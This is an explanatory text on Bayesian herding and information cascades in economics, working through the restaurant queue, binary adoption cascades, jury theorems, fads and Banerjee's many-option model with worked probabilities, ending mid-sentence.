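# Bayesian Social Learning: Herding and Information Cascades among Agents Who Act Once or Myopically

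## The setting: private evidence, visible choices and one decision each

In economics, social learning means updating one's beliefs by watching what other people do, seeing how things turn out for them, or talking to them. The Bayesian theory of social learning assumes that people update their beliefs by the laws of probability, that they know everyone else does too, and that each has a little private evidence the others cannot see. The theory dates from around 1990. Its best-known result is that a long line of rational people can get a question wrong one after another, even when they hold ample evidence between them to settle it.

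Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example in which 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everybody knows that A is better with probability 51 percent and B with probability 49 percent. Each person also has a private signal that favours one restaurant but may be wrong, and all the signals are of the same quality. People arrive one at a time, see where the earlier arrivals went, and choose. In the example, 99 people have signals for B, but the one person with a signal for A arrives first.

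The first person goes to A, since the prior and the signal both favour it. The second has a signal for B. She can tell from the first person's choice that the first signal favoured A, because a signal for B would have outweighed so slight a prior. The two signals are equally good and cancel, so she follows the prior and goes to A. She would have gone to A with the opposite signal as well, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, also has a signal for B, and also goes to A. The other 97 have signals for B too, and go to A for the same reason. Even if each signal is right only 55 percent of the time, the hundred signals together put the odds in favour of B at more than 300 million to one.

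The bad outcome here comes from the order of arrival. If the person with the A signal were second in line, only that person would eat at A, and if the same person were any further back, all 100 would go to B. Banerjee also considers a second person who always follows her own signal. The third person would then see one choice for each restaurant, each based on a real signal, and would follow his own signal to B, as would the people behind him. When the second person instead joins the first diner, she raises her own chance of the better meal from 49 percent to 51, but the 98 people behind her lose the benefit of her signal. Banerjee calls this loss the "herd externality". The more general term is information externality, the loss to later people when someone's choice does not reveal that person's private signal.

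The example has all the parts of the standard model, which *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) sets out in its current form. The state is the unknown fact that determines which action is best (here, which restaurant is better). It never changes, and everyone starts with the same prior probabilities for it. Agents act one at a time in an order they do not choose, and nobody may wait. Before acting, each agent receives a private signal and sees every earlier action. Nobody sees anyone else's signal or finds out how an earlier choice turned out. All agents have the same tastes, and no action is best in every state, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn.

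The model also assumes that the signals are independent given the state. Someone who already knew which restaurant was better could not infer anything about one person's signal from another's. Ninety-nine people who had all read the same review would not have 99 independent signals.

### Reading a choice as evidence

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability of one state divided by the probability of the other. Bayes' rule then amounts to a single multiplication:

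odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is better ÷ probability of the evidence if B is better)

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose each signal is right two times in three. A signal for A is then twice as likely if A is better as if B is better, so it doubles the odds on A, and a signal for B halves them. The table gives the odds of A to B for the first agents in the queue.

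| Person | Odds from what everyone can see | With a signal for A | With a signal for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 : 49 | 102 : 49, goes to A | 51 : 98, goes to B |
| Second, after seeing A | 102 : 49 | 204 : 49, goes to A | 102 : 98, goes to A |
| Third, after seeing A and A | 102 : 49 | 204 : 49, goes to A | 102 : 98, goes to A |

The second column shows the public belief, which is the probability of a state given only what everyone can observe before the next agent acts. For the second person it is 102 in 151, or about 68 percent for A. The private belief is the probability of a state given only one agent's private signal, calculated as if the two states were equally likely beforehand. Here it is two thirds for whichever restaurant the signal favours. An agent multiplies the public odds for A by the private odds for A, then chooses A if the product is above one and B if it is below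 one.

The public odds are the same in the second and third rows, although the third person has seen one more choice of A. Each choice multiplies the odds by its probability if A is better divided by its probability if B is better. For the first person's choice of A, this ratio is two thirds over one third, so the choice is as strong as one private signal. The second person chooses A whatever her signal, so the probability is 1 in both states and the ratio is 1. The odds therefore stay the same for the third person and everyone after.

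### Solving the game from the front

Working out those ratios requires knowing how each person turns signals into choices. A Bayesian equilibrium describes this. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible combination of earlier choices and private signal. A Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each person, in which everyone knows the others' strategies but not their signals, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the best action. It requires no agreement among the agents, only that nobody could do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

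In most games with moves in sequence one has to reason backwards from the end, because an early mover must anticipate the replies. This game is easier. As Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, point out, an individual's payoff does not depend on what later individuals do, so nobody has a reason to act with an eye to influencing them. The first person faces an ordinary decision with no one to interpret. The second can work through that decision too, and so knows what the first choice reveals. The third can work through both, and so on down the line. (A diner who hates a crowded room does care who comes in afterwards, and for that diner the method fails.)

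Working forward in this way gives one equilibrium, except where someone is exactly indifferent. The restaurant example uses a 51 to 49 prior to prevent a tie. With an even prior, the second person's signal for B would leave her with odds of one to one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume that an indifferent person tosses a fair coin, while Banerjee assumes that she follows her own signal, a convention meant to minimize herding. The convention matters because a different one in Banerjee's formal model permits an equilibrium in which almost everybody follows the first decision maker or the first person to deviate. Bayes' rule is also undefined if the fiftieth diner chooses B, which the equilibrium rules out, because the ratio is zero over zero. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume that later people treat her as if she had taken the expected action.

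Much of this simplicity disappears when people act repeatedly, because a choice today can change what others do tomorrow and so how much their actions reveal. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, note that a patient agent may take the worse action now in order to learn more later. An agent's best action then depends on what the others will infer from it, which depends on what they think that agent believes about them. Most modellers avoid this problem by assuming myopic agents, who maximise the expected payoff of the current choice and ignore its effect on what they learn later. They do so mainly for tractability, but patient agents sometimes behave this way too. Migrow (2022), in *Strategic Observational Learning*, studies two agents who choose repeatedly and finds that myopic play is an equilibrium, however patient they are, when the problem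 is symmetric between good and bad states, but not when signals are asymmetric and there is no final period.

### Herds, cascades and learning

The usual benchmark for judging how badly a queue does is a world where everyone can see the earlier signals as well as the earlier actions, as described in the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). If signals are right two times in three, then by the law of large numbers the share that favours the better restaurant settles at two thirds, so correct signals outnumber wrong ones by about one for every three people. Each surplus signal doubles the odds on the truth, so the odds grow without limit. After 100 visible signals, the chance that no more than half of them are right is about 4 in 10,000. When only actions are visible and B is the better restaurant, the first person has a signal for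 A one time in three, and then all 100 people choose the wrong restaurant.

People end up doing the same thing in the benchmark world too, so it helps to distinguish three terms that everyday speech runs together. A herd occurs when, from some point on, everyone takes the same action, and it is a wrong herd if that action is not the best one. An information cascade occurs when an agent's best action is the same whatever their private signal, so others can infer nothing from the action. Learning means that the probability that late agents choose the best action tends to one. In the restaurant queue, a cascade begins with the second person, the herd includes the first, and there is no learning.

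A herd can form without a cascade, and a cascade can occur without a herd. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that herds must form in settings where cascades may never start. Each person in such a herd could have received a private signal strong enough to make them break away, but from some point on nobody receives one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a model by Eyster and colleagues that produces a cascade without a herd. Each earlier customer makes an option a little less attractive. If that reduction is a tenth of the value of being right, and people are nearly certain that A is better, they choose A until it leads by ten customers. The next person chooses B, which cuts the lead to nine, and the one after chooses A. The choices alternate from then on, although nobody is using a private signal.

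Chen uses a more exact definition of learning, in which expected payoffs approach what people would earn if they knew the state. Learning fails in this sense if, for example, the public belief settles at 80 percent for one of two actions, because everyone then takes that action and there is a one-in-five chance that they are all wrong. Chen calls this failure "herding", whereas Banerjee uses "herd behavior" for something close to a cascade.

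The agents so far gain nothing from making the same choice as others, though real people often do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch list the older explanations of uniform behaviour: sanctions on deviants, payoffs that rise with the number who make the same choice (as with driving on the right), and a taste for conforming. They add communication, in which early choosers explain the merits of the options to later ones. If it is honest and free, communication amounts to the public-signals benchmark and leads people to the right answer. Reputation is another motive. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who copy their peers to avoid being singled out for evaluation or to appear able.

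Conformity can look the same from outside whether people fear sanctions, benefit from making the same choice as others, or copy others for information. The difference shows when something disturbs the pattern. Conformity based on sanctions or on payoffs from numbers becomes harder to disrupt the longer it lasts, while copying for information may still depend on one or two early signals, however long it has lasted. These motives can also combine, and a small amount of one can change the effect of another. In the restaurant example, if the prior is even and diners get a tiny bonus for eating where more of the earlier diners went, a second diner who would otherwise have been indifferent copies the first.

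### Where the models came from

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. His solution to this problem was the price system. Economists went on to study learning from prices, and learning between two people who exchange opinions, but formal work on many people watching one another dates mostly from the early 1990s. Banerjee had a version of the restaurant paper in 1989, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, working independently, built theirs partly on a draft that Welch wrote the same year. Both papers appeared in 1992, as did *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades* (Welch, 1992), which applies the idea to a company selling its shares to the public for the first time. Investors whom the seller approaches late can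 see whether the early ones bought, and they may rationally ignore their own information. In Welch's model, such offerings succeed or fail quickly, and even an issuer who is indifferent to risk may set the price low enough to rule out failure.

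## How a cascade starts, how often it is wrong and how easily it breaks

In the restaurant queue, a prior that slightly favoured one restaurant was enough to start a cascade with the second person. Bikhchandani and colleagues remove that bias in their binary model, which can be solved exactly. People decide in turn whether to adopt something new, such as a variety of seed, or reject it. Adopting costs one half and brings a gain of either one or nothing, which are equally likely beforehand. A person should therefore adopt when the probability that the gain is one is above one half. Each person has a private signal, either favourable or unfavourable, that is right with probability p, which is above one half and the same for everyone. A person whose evidence balances exactly tosses a fair coin.

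### A lead of two

The first person follows her signal, so everyone can infer it from her choice. Suppose she adopts. If the second person's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and he tosses the coin. His adoption is weaker evidence than hers because it may have resulted from the coin toss. He adopts with probability (1 + p)/2 if adoption is the right choice and (2 − p)/2 if it is the wrong one. With p = 0.7, her adoption multiplies the odds that adoption is right by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and his multiplies them by 1.7/1.3, or about 1.31.

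The third person now faces odds of about 3.05 to 1 in favour of adopting. An unfavourable signal of her own would cancel the evidence from the first person's choice, but the second person's choice would still favour adoption. She therefore adopts whatever her signal, and a cascade begins. Two rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two people choose differently, their signals must have been opposite, so the odds return to 1 to 1 and the third person is in the same position as the first.

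Later agents need to know only the lead, which is the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections. It starts at zero and moves by one with each choice. When the lead is plus one or minus one, the next choice either returns it to zero or takes it to plus two or minus two, where learning stops. After that, the lead keeps growing but the public odds stay the same.

The probabilities follow from the same steps. Suppose that adopting is right. The first two people both adopt with probability p(1 + p)/2, both reject with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, and disagree with probability p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 these come to 0.595, 0.195 and 0.21. After a disagreement the process starts afresh, so the chance C that the queue ends in the correct cascade satisfies

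C = p(1 + p)/2 + p(1 − p) × C

which gives

C = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

When p = 0.7, the probability of a correct cascade is 0.595/0.79, or about 0.753. The queue ends in the wrong cascade with probability about 0.247, while a person deciding alone is wrong with probability 0.30.

Seeing other people's choices therefore helps only a little, and the benefit stops growing almost at once. The second person gains nothing on average. If his signal agrees with the first person's, he makes the same choice he would have made alone, and if it disagrees, tossing a coin does no better than following his own signal. Both people are right 70 percent of the time. The third and fourth people are right 74.2 percent of the time, the fifth 75.1 percent, and nobody after that more than 75.3 percent.

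The table gives the long-run result for signals of different quality. The last column comes from the revised version of *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, in which a person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their private signal. Under this rule, the chance of a correct cascade is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Chance that one signal is right | No cascade after two people (coin toss) | Crowd ends up right (coin toss) | Crowd ends up right (own signal) |
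|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 24% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 21% | 75.3% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 16% | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 94.0% | 98.8% |

In a tie, both actions are equally good, so people lose nothing by following their own signal, and later people can infer that signal from the choice because they know it wasn't a coin toss. At p = 0.7, replacing the coin toss with this rule raises the crowd's accuracy by nine percentage points, more than the five points that the coin-tossing crowd gains over a person alone. The exact figures in this model therefore depend a good deal on the tie rule, though under either rule a cascade forms early and may be wrong.

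Weak signals hardly delay a cascade. Even with p barely above one half, each pair of people has about three chances in four of starting one, and the chance that none has started after ten people is below 0.1 percent. At p = 0.7, an average of about two and a half people act on private evidence before everyone else starts copying. When signals are very weak, the crowd is also almost no more accurate than a person acting alone. If each person alone would be right 51 percent of the time, an unlimited sequence of people settles on the right choice 51.3 percent of the time.

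### Why a cascade has to start

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that the probability that a cascade has started tends to one as the queue grows, even when the gain and the private signal can each take any finite number of values, not just two. They assume that every signal value can occur whatever the true gain, that higher signals are better news, and that the gain never exactly equals the cost.

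Their proof starts from the fact that a cascade never ends by itself, because it leaves the public odds unchanged. So if someone far down the queue is still using private evidence, everyone ahead of them must have used theirs too, and each choice showed whether a signal lay above or below some cutoff. A finite list of signals has only finitely many cutoffs, so in a long queue at least one cutoff recurs many times. The choices people make at that cutoff are like repeated draws from one distribution, and by the law of large numbers they eventually identify the true gain almost with certainty. One more signal from a finite list can multiply the odds only by a limited factor, which is not enough to overturn near certainty, so eventually no signal can change anyone's choice.

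A cascade starts at the latest when the crowd is nearly certain, but it can start much earlier. In the binary model it starts at odds of about 3 to 1, so the crowd can stop learning while it still has a substantial chance of being wrong. The proof depends on the limit on the strength of a single signal, and its conclusion can fail without that limit.

### What a hundred people's agreement is worth

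Suppose that p = 0.7 and a newcomer sees that all 100 people before him have adopted. The first two choices put the odds that adoption is right at 3.05 to 1, a probability of 75.3 percent, and the other 98 add no information. A single favourable signal would have given odds of 2.33 to 1, so the 100 choices together carry about as much information as one and a third signals.

One hundred independent signals favouring adoption would each multiply the odds by 2.33, for combined odds of about 10³⁷ to 1. A newcomer who took the 100 adoptions for 100 separate judgements would therefore overstate the odds by a factor of more than 10³⁶. If the newcomer sees 99 adoptions and one rejection, the odds are still 3.05 to 1, because the rejection must have come from one of the first two people, whose choices cancelled out.

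*Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives a general version called the Two-Signal Principle. If there are two possible states and signal strength is limited, the public belief never contains as much evidence as two of the strongest signals. Signals can affect choices only while the strongest signal can overturn the public belief, so the belief must contain less evidence than that one signal. The next choice can then add at most the evidence of one more such signal.

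The case for trusting large majorities rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. Then the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches one. With 101 such voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 13 times in a million.

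People in a cascade meet the theorem's condition on competence, since each of them is right 75.3 percent of the time, more often than the jurors. The theorem fails for them because they are all right or all wrong together, so a majority of any size is wrong as often as one of its members.

Votes can fail to be independent even without a queue. Secret ballots stop votes from influencing one another, but voters who heard the same lying witness will still tend to make the same mistake. Theorists often respond by assuming independence only once whatever the voters have in common is held fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that works only if the votes do not influence one another directly, and in a queue they do. The shared evidence will also be misleading in some cases, and most voters will then be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore prefer a theorem in which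 voters face helpful evidence more often than misleading evidence. Larger majorities are then still more reliable, but the chance that they are right tends to a limit below one, equal to the probability that the evidence is helpful plus half the probability that it points neither way.

A queue is an extreme case of this last theorem if we treat the early choices as the shared evidence. Given those choices, the people who arrive after the cascade starts are either all certain to be right or all certain to be wrong. The limit is the probability that the early choices point the right way, which is 75.3 percent at p = 0.7.

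### Whether people can reason their way out

All this assumes that people update correctly. *Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) uses formal logic to test whether very thoughtful people, who know how cascades work, would notice that they were in one and stop deferring to the crowd.

In their example, an urn in a room is equally likely to hold two white balls and one black or one white and two black. People enter one at a time, draw a ball, look at it, put it back, and write on a public board whether they think the urn is mostly white or mostly black. Only correct guesses earn a reward, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced guesses the color of their own ball. This is the binary model with p = 2/3. If the urn is mostly black, the first two people both draw white one time in nine. They then both guess mostly white, and everyone after them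 does the same.

Baltag and colleagues wrote the example in a logic that tracks what each person believes about the urn, about other people's beliefs, and so on without limit. It represents the situation as a set of possible worlds, one for each combination of urn and draws. A public guess removes every world in which the guesser would have guessed otherwise. The first two guesses each remove worlds, but the third removes none because the third person would guess the white urn in every remaining world. They prove that from then on everyone considers the white urn more likely. The odds are at least 4 to 1 for those who have yet to draw and at least 2 to 1 for those who have drawn, whatever the colour of the ball. By then it is also common knowledge that a cascade has begun, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

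Knowing that a cascade has started does not help the fourth person, because she can only conclude that she should ignore the third person's guess, which she already does. The first two guesses did depend on the balls drawn, so even if she draws a black ball, the odds are still 2 to 1 against the guess it supports. She would be right two times in three by guessing from her own ball and four times in five by following the board. Ignoring the board would give later people one more useful guess but lower her own accuracy by 13 percentage points.

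Baltag and colleagues get the same cascade even when people do no probability calculations and merely count the pieces of evidence on each side. They point out that secret guesses followed by a majority vote, or a rule that everyone must report the colour of the ball, would avoid the cascade. Both change what people can see of one another, which a single person cannot do by reasoning.

### How little it takes to break a cascade

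A little new evidence can end a cascade, because the public odds stop rising once it starts. Suppose that p = 0.7 and a thousand people in a row have adopted. The public odds for adoption are about 3 to 1, the same as after the first two adoptions. A research institute then publishes one unfavourable signal of the same quality as the private ones. This divides the odds by 2.33 and leaves them at 1.31 to 1. The next person adopts if her own signal is favourable and rejects if it is unfavourable, so her choice reveals her signal again.

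If she adopts, the odds go back to 3.05 and the cascade resumes. If she and the next person both reject, the odds fall to 0.24 and a cascade of rejection begins. After this unfavourable disclosure, a crowd that was wrong to adopt switches to rejecting with probability 62 percent, and one that was right to adopt switches with probability 11 percent. Averaged over favourable and unfavourable signals, disclosing one signal raises the chance that the crowd ends up right from 75.3 to 83.5 percent.

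A disclosed signal can break a cascade even if it is less accurate than the private ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that it need only offset the last choice before the cascade began, which may have been made by flipping a coin. In their model any accuracy above (1 + p)/3 is enough, which is 56.7 percent when p = 0.7. A person with better evidence can also break a cascade. At the same p, someone late in the queue whose own signal is right more than 75.3 percent of the time will follow it against the crowd, and if others know how good her evidence is, her choice gives them new information.

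Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that the crowd eventually settles on the correct choice if each person has at least some fixed chance of being preceded by a new public disclosure. They calculate that, at p = 0.75, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the time the thousandth person acts is 81 percent without any disclosure, 86 percent with an average of one disclosure per thousand people, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

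Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest several real examples of cascades, which fit the model only loosely. Sociologists who interviewed Iowa farmers about hybrid corn found that the farmers planted it, on average, nine years after first hearing of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues read this as a cascade of rejection that better information eventually broke. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers who planted a hybrid variety rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 because the villagers disliked the taste. They learned this by eating the corn, whereas nobody in the model learns how a choice turned out.

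Tonsillectomy is a better fit. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children for decades without any controlled study. In England in 1938 the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times that average in others, and investigators could find no cause except differences in medical opinion. Separate queues with different first movers would produce this pattern, but so would local training or doctors' fear of standing out among their colleagues, and the regional rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

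### Leaders who are slightly too good, and early news that does harm

Because so much depends on the first few choices, small differences in who makes them can have large effects. Suppose everyone's signal is right 70 percent of the time, except the first person's, which is right 71 percent of the time. The second person can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal disagrees, he follows her because hers is slightly more accurate. Everyone after him also follows her, so the whole queue is right 71 percent of the time.

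If the first person's signal is instead right only 69 percent of the time, a second person whose signal disagrees follows his own. His choice therefore always reveals his signal, and the third person can learn from two signals. The crowd's long-run accuracy is then 80.4 percent, about nine points higher than with a leader who is right 71 percent of the time. The second person is the only follower who would prefer the more accurate leader, because following her makes him right 71 percent of the time instead of 70.

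Bikhchandani and colleagues call such first movers fashion leaders, and expect the best-informed people to act first because they have the least to gain by waiting. A campaign to improve sanitary practice in a village should therefore concentrate on its early and well-informed leaders. The crowd would do better if the least informed went first, but Bikhchandani and colleagues find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself. They concede that a first person whose choice determines what everyone else does is often unrealistic, and expect a leader to have a large but not total influence when signals are more varied.

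Public news that arrives before anyone acts can make the crowd less accurate, just as a slightly better-informed leader can. If private signals are right 70 percent of the time, an announcement that is right 71 percent of the time outweighs any one of them. Everyone follows it, so the crowd is right 71 percent of the time, compared with 75.3 percent without the announcement. The first two people each gain one percentage point of accuracy, and everyone from the third onwards loses. An announcement that is right more than 75.3 percent of the time helps everyone.

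The loss can fall even on the second person. Bikhchandani and colleagues show this in an example where adopting costs 0.555 and each private signal is bad, middling or good. Based on one signal alone, the probability of the gain is 0.33, 0.56 or 0.67, respectively. The first person adopts unless her signal is bad, so if she rejects, the second person knows her signal was bad. The second person's expected gain, after the cost, is 0.0425.

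Everyone then hears a public announcement that is right only 51 percent of the time. If it is unfavourable, it lowers the first person's probability after a middling signal from 0.56 to 0.55, just below the cost, so she rejects. A rejection may now mean either a bad signal or a middling one, and middling signals are more common. The second person's expected gain falls by more than a quarter, to 0.0311, even though he has the announcement as well as her choice and his own signal. The first person's expected gain rises slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0130.

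The example works only because the middling signal lies within 0.005 of the point of indifference, so a nearly uninformative announcement can change the first person's choice. It proves that early news can do harm, but not how often it does. Bikhchandani and colleagues nonetheless conclude that health authorities may do more harm than good by rushing out sketchy findings, such as the early reports on oat bran, whereas strong evidence, such as that on smoking, probably helps everyone. If everyone's signals are of the same kind, an announcement made after a cascade has begun does no such harm. People's choices no longer carry information that the announcement could reduce, so everyone welcomes it.

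### Fads

Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a state that may change. In their example p is 0.9, and a cascade has almost certainly formed by the hundredth person. Before the next person acts, there is a 10 percent chance that a fresh toss of a fair coin decides the value of adopting. Half the time the toss leaves the value the same, so the right choice changes with probability 5 percent. If people could see all the earlier signals, behaviour would change with probability very close to 5 percent. When they see only actions, the probability is at least 9.35 percent, which is 87 percent higher.

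At p = 0.9, a cascade is right with probability 94.0 percent. The possible change lowers that to 89.6 percent, just below the 90 percent accuracy of one signal. Person 101 therefore switches if her signal contradicts the crowd's choice, and if person 102 also gets a contrary signal, the opposite cascade starts. People abandon the crowd because its choice may be outdated, though it usually is not.

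Most of these reversals are improvements. Of the 9.35 percentage points, 3.8 are cases in which the right choice has changed and the crowd follows it. Another 4.7 are cases in which the right choice is the same but the original cascade was wrong, so the reversal corrects it. Only 0.9 are cases in which two misleading signals turn the crowd away from what is now the right choice.

The example's result also depends on the numbers chosen. A contrary signal breaks the old cascade only if the chance of a fresh toss is greater than p(1 − p), which is 9 percent at p = 0.9. If the chance were 8 percent, the cascade would continue whatever signals people received, so behaviour would never change even though the right choice sometimes would. At p = 0.7, the chance of a fresh toss must exceed 21 percent.

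The result becomes more robust when the state can change at any time. Huang (2022), in *The Emergence of Fads in a Changing World*, studies a queue in which the state switches between two values with a small fixed probability before each person acts. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced copies the person in front. During a cascade nobody reveals anything new, while the chance that the state has changed keeps growing, so the public belief drifts back towards one half until a single contrary signal is again enough to change someone's action. Cascades still form, but none lasts forever, as Moscarini and colleagues showed in 1998 in a nearly identical model.

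If signals are right 80 percent of the time and the state switches with probability 1 percent per period, no cascade lasts longer than 19 people. When a cascade ends, the next person follows her own signal. If it agrees with the crowd, the cascade resumes, and if it does not, she switches. Huang proves that in the long run actions change more often than the state, even though the state can change and change back without anyone noticing. This holds for every signal accuracy, provided that the state changes slowly enough for cascades to form. In this example the state changes on average once every 100 periods, and the action changes at least once every 61.

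Copying still makes behaviour much steadier. If these people ignored one another and followed their own signals, two neighbours in the queue would choose differently about a third of the time, because one signal in five is wrong.

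## Banerjee's model: copying when there are many options

In Banerjee's formal model, people choose among infinitely many options, and whole crowds can still settle on a wrong one. Cascades therefore don't arise only because people have two actions to choose from, as in the queues described so far, where each person's choice reveals little of what she knows.

The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. One of them is correct and pays a fixed sum. The others pay nothing, however close they are to the correct one, and beforehand every number is equally likely to be correct. Each person receives a signal with probability α. The signal is a single number, which is correct with probability β and is otherwise drawn at random from the interval. People who receive a signal do not know whether it is correct. Everyone chooses in turn and sees all the earlier choices, but not whether the people who made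 them had signals.

Ties are common in this model, and Banerjee breaks them with three assumptions that minimize herding. Under assumption A, a person without a signal chooses 0 if nobody before her has chosen anything else. The correct number is exactly 0 with probability zero, so others can infer that she had no signal, whereas they could have mistaken a random number for a signal. Under assumption B, a person who is indifferent between following her own signal and copying someone else's choice follows her own signal, and so reveals it.

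Under assumption C, a person who is indifferent between copying several earlier people follows the one who chose the highest number. If earlier people have chosen 0.3 and 0.8 once each, someone without a signal chooses 0.8. Anyone who chooses 0.3 must therefore have a signal for it, so later people can tell that he isn't just copying.

### Who copies whom

The first person chooses the number her signal indicates, or 0 if she has no signal. The second person copies her if he has no signal. If his signal indicates a different number from the one she chose, the two numbers are equally likely to be correct, so he follows his own signal under assumption B.

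Suppose the first two people both choose 0.62 and the third has a signal for 0.35. The first person must have had a signal for 0.62, since otherwise she would have chosen 0, and her signal is as good as the third person's. The second person's choice tips the balance. If 0.62 is correct, he chose it either because he had no signal, which has probability 1 − α, or because he had a true one, which has probability αβ. If 0.35 is correct, he can only have lacked a signal. The odds of 0.62 against 0.35 are therefore

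(1 − α + αβ) : (1 − α)

and they always favour 0.62. When α and β are both one half, the odds are 3 to 2. Since both signals may be false, 0.62 is correct with probability 3/7, 0.35 with probability 2/7, and some other number with probability 2/7. The third person joins the other two even though their number is more likely to be wrong than right. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a cascade has begun.

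False signals are random points on a continuous interval, so the probability that two of them match is zero. If someone's signal matches a number that an earlier person has chosen, her signal and the one behind that choice must both be true. She therefore follows her signal, whatever the others have chosen.

Such matches matter when people have tried several numbers. As long as everyone who arrives has a signal, each person either tries a new number or confirms an old one. The first person without a signal copies the highest number tried so far, unless someone has already confirmed another. From then on, everyone whose signal matches no earlier choice copies too. If the crowd is choosing 0.8 but 0.3 is correct and someone has tried it, a person with a signal for 0.3 will eventually arrive and choose it. Nobody chooses 0.3 without a signal for it, so everyone after her knows that it is correct.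 One person can overturn a herd of any size this way, but only if somebody tried the correct number before the copying began.

To follow these rules, people need to know only how many others chose each number, not the order of the choices. The results therefore also hold for people who see how full each restaurant is but not who arrived first.

### How often nobody finds the right option

The probability that nobody ever chooses the correct number follows from these rules. People who arrive before anyone has had a signal choose 0 and change nothing. The first person with a signal is wrong with probability 1 − β. After her, each new person has a false signal with probability α(1 − β), which adds another wrong number, or no signal with probability 1 − α, which starts the copying. Any number of false signals may come before the copying starts, so the probability of failure is

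(1 − β) × [1 + α(1 − β) + α²(1 − β)² + …] × (1 − α) = (1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

When α = β = 1/2, this is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or one third. As β falls towards zero, failure becomes almost certain. As α rises towards one, the probability of failure falls to zero, because only people without signals start the copying. If everyone had a signal, people would keep trying new numbers until two people chose the same number, which would be correct.

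When people cannot see one another's choices, a large group almost certainly includes someone who chooses the correct number. A share αβ of them, one quarter in the example, have true signals and choose correctly, so the chance that all of 100 such people miss the correct number is about 3 in 10 trillion. But people do better on average when they can watch one another. In two thirds of crowds somebody tries the correct number in time and nearly everyone ends up choosing it, so people far down the queue are right about 67 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. The isolated people together hold enough evidence to identify the correct number, because it is the only one that two of them would choose, but none of them can see the others' choices.

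### Keeping the early people apart

Banerjee argues that people can do better on average if the first few choose without seeing one another's choices and everyone else then sees them. Suppose there are 1,000 people, α = β = 1/2, and an organiser keeps the first 30 from seeing one another's choices. Those with signals follow them and the rest choose at random, so two people can agree on a number only if both have true signals. The chance that at least two of the 30 have true signals is 99.8 percent. The other 970 people see all the earlier choices and go to the number that appears more than once. On average about 976 of the 1,000 people are right, compared with at most 667 when everyone can see earlier choices from the start.

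The arrangement leaves the first 30 people worse off as a group, since each of them is right only one time in four. The thirtieth person would have been right about two times in three in an open queue, and so would have good reason to object. Banerjee therefore imagines asking people before they know their place in the queue, when each has a 3 percent chance of being among the first 30. Everyone would then agree to the arrangement. As the population grows, the organiser can isolate more people while making them a smaller share of the total, and the share of people who choose wrongly tends to zero.

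A system of rewards could do the same without hiding anything. If everyone who is right receives the same reward, and anyone who copies a wrong option faces a heavy penalty, nobody copies without being certain. People with signals then follow them, and people without signals try new numbers, until the first repeated choice reveals the right one. It is unclear who could impose such penalties on diners. Isolating a few early choosers is more practical. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2000) studies these "guinea pigs" both for a planner and for a firm selling a product, and uses them to explain some promotional activity.

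### A prize for being first

In many fields, such as Banerjee's example of academic research, the first person to find the right answer earns more than those who follow. If the first person to choose the correct number gets a larger prize than those who choose it later, people with signals have a reason not to copy. They still join the crowd eventually, because people without signals keep copying and each new follower makes the crowd's number look more likely to be correct.

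With α = β = 1/2, the third person in the earlier example has a 2/7 chance of the first prize if she follows her own signal and a 3/7 chance of the smaller prize if she copies. She copies if the smaller prize is worth more than two thirds of the first prize, and the herd then forms as before. If the smaller prize is worth only a tenth of the first, she follows her own signal. But each further person who chooses 0.62 multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5, so once seven people in a row have chosen it, even someone with a signal for another number chooses it too.

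A large enough prize for originality would eliminate herding, and patents could be seen as such a prize. But Banerjee doubts that societies introduce these prizes wherever herding is harmful, because patent protection seems to vary a great deal from case to case and no such scheme is feasible for choices such as where to eat.

### When a choice reveals the evidence behind it

A continuous range of options does not prevent cascades in Banerjee's model, but it does in a similar-looking one he uses for comparison. In the comparison model, people take turns guessing an unknown number, and each loses the squared distance between their guess and the truth. Each private signal equals the truth plus a normally distributed error. With this loss, the best guess is the expected value of the unknown number, which is a weighted average of the available evidence. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others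 and herding*, explains that each piece of evidence is weighted in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

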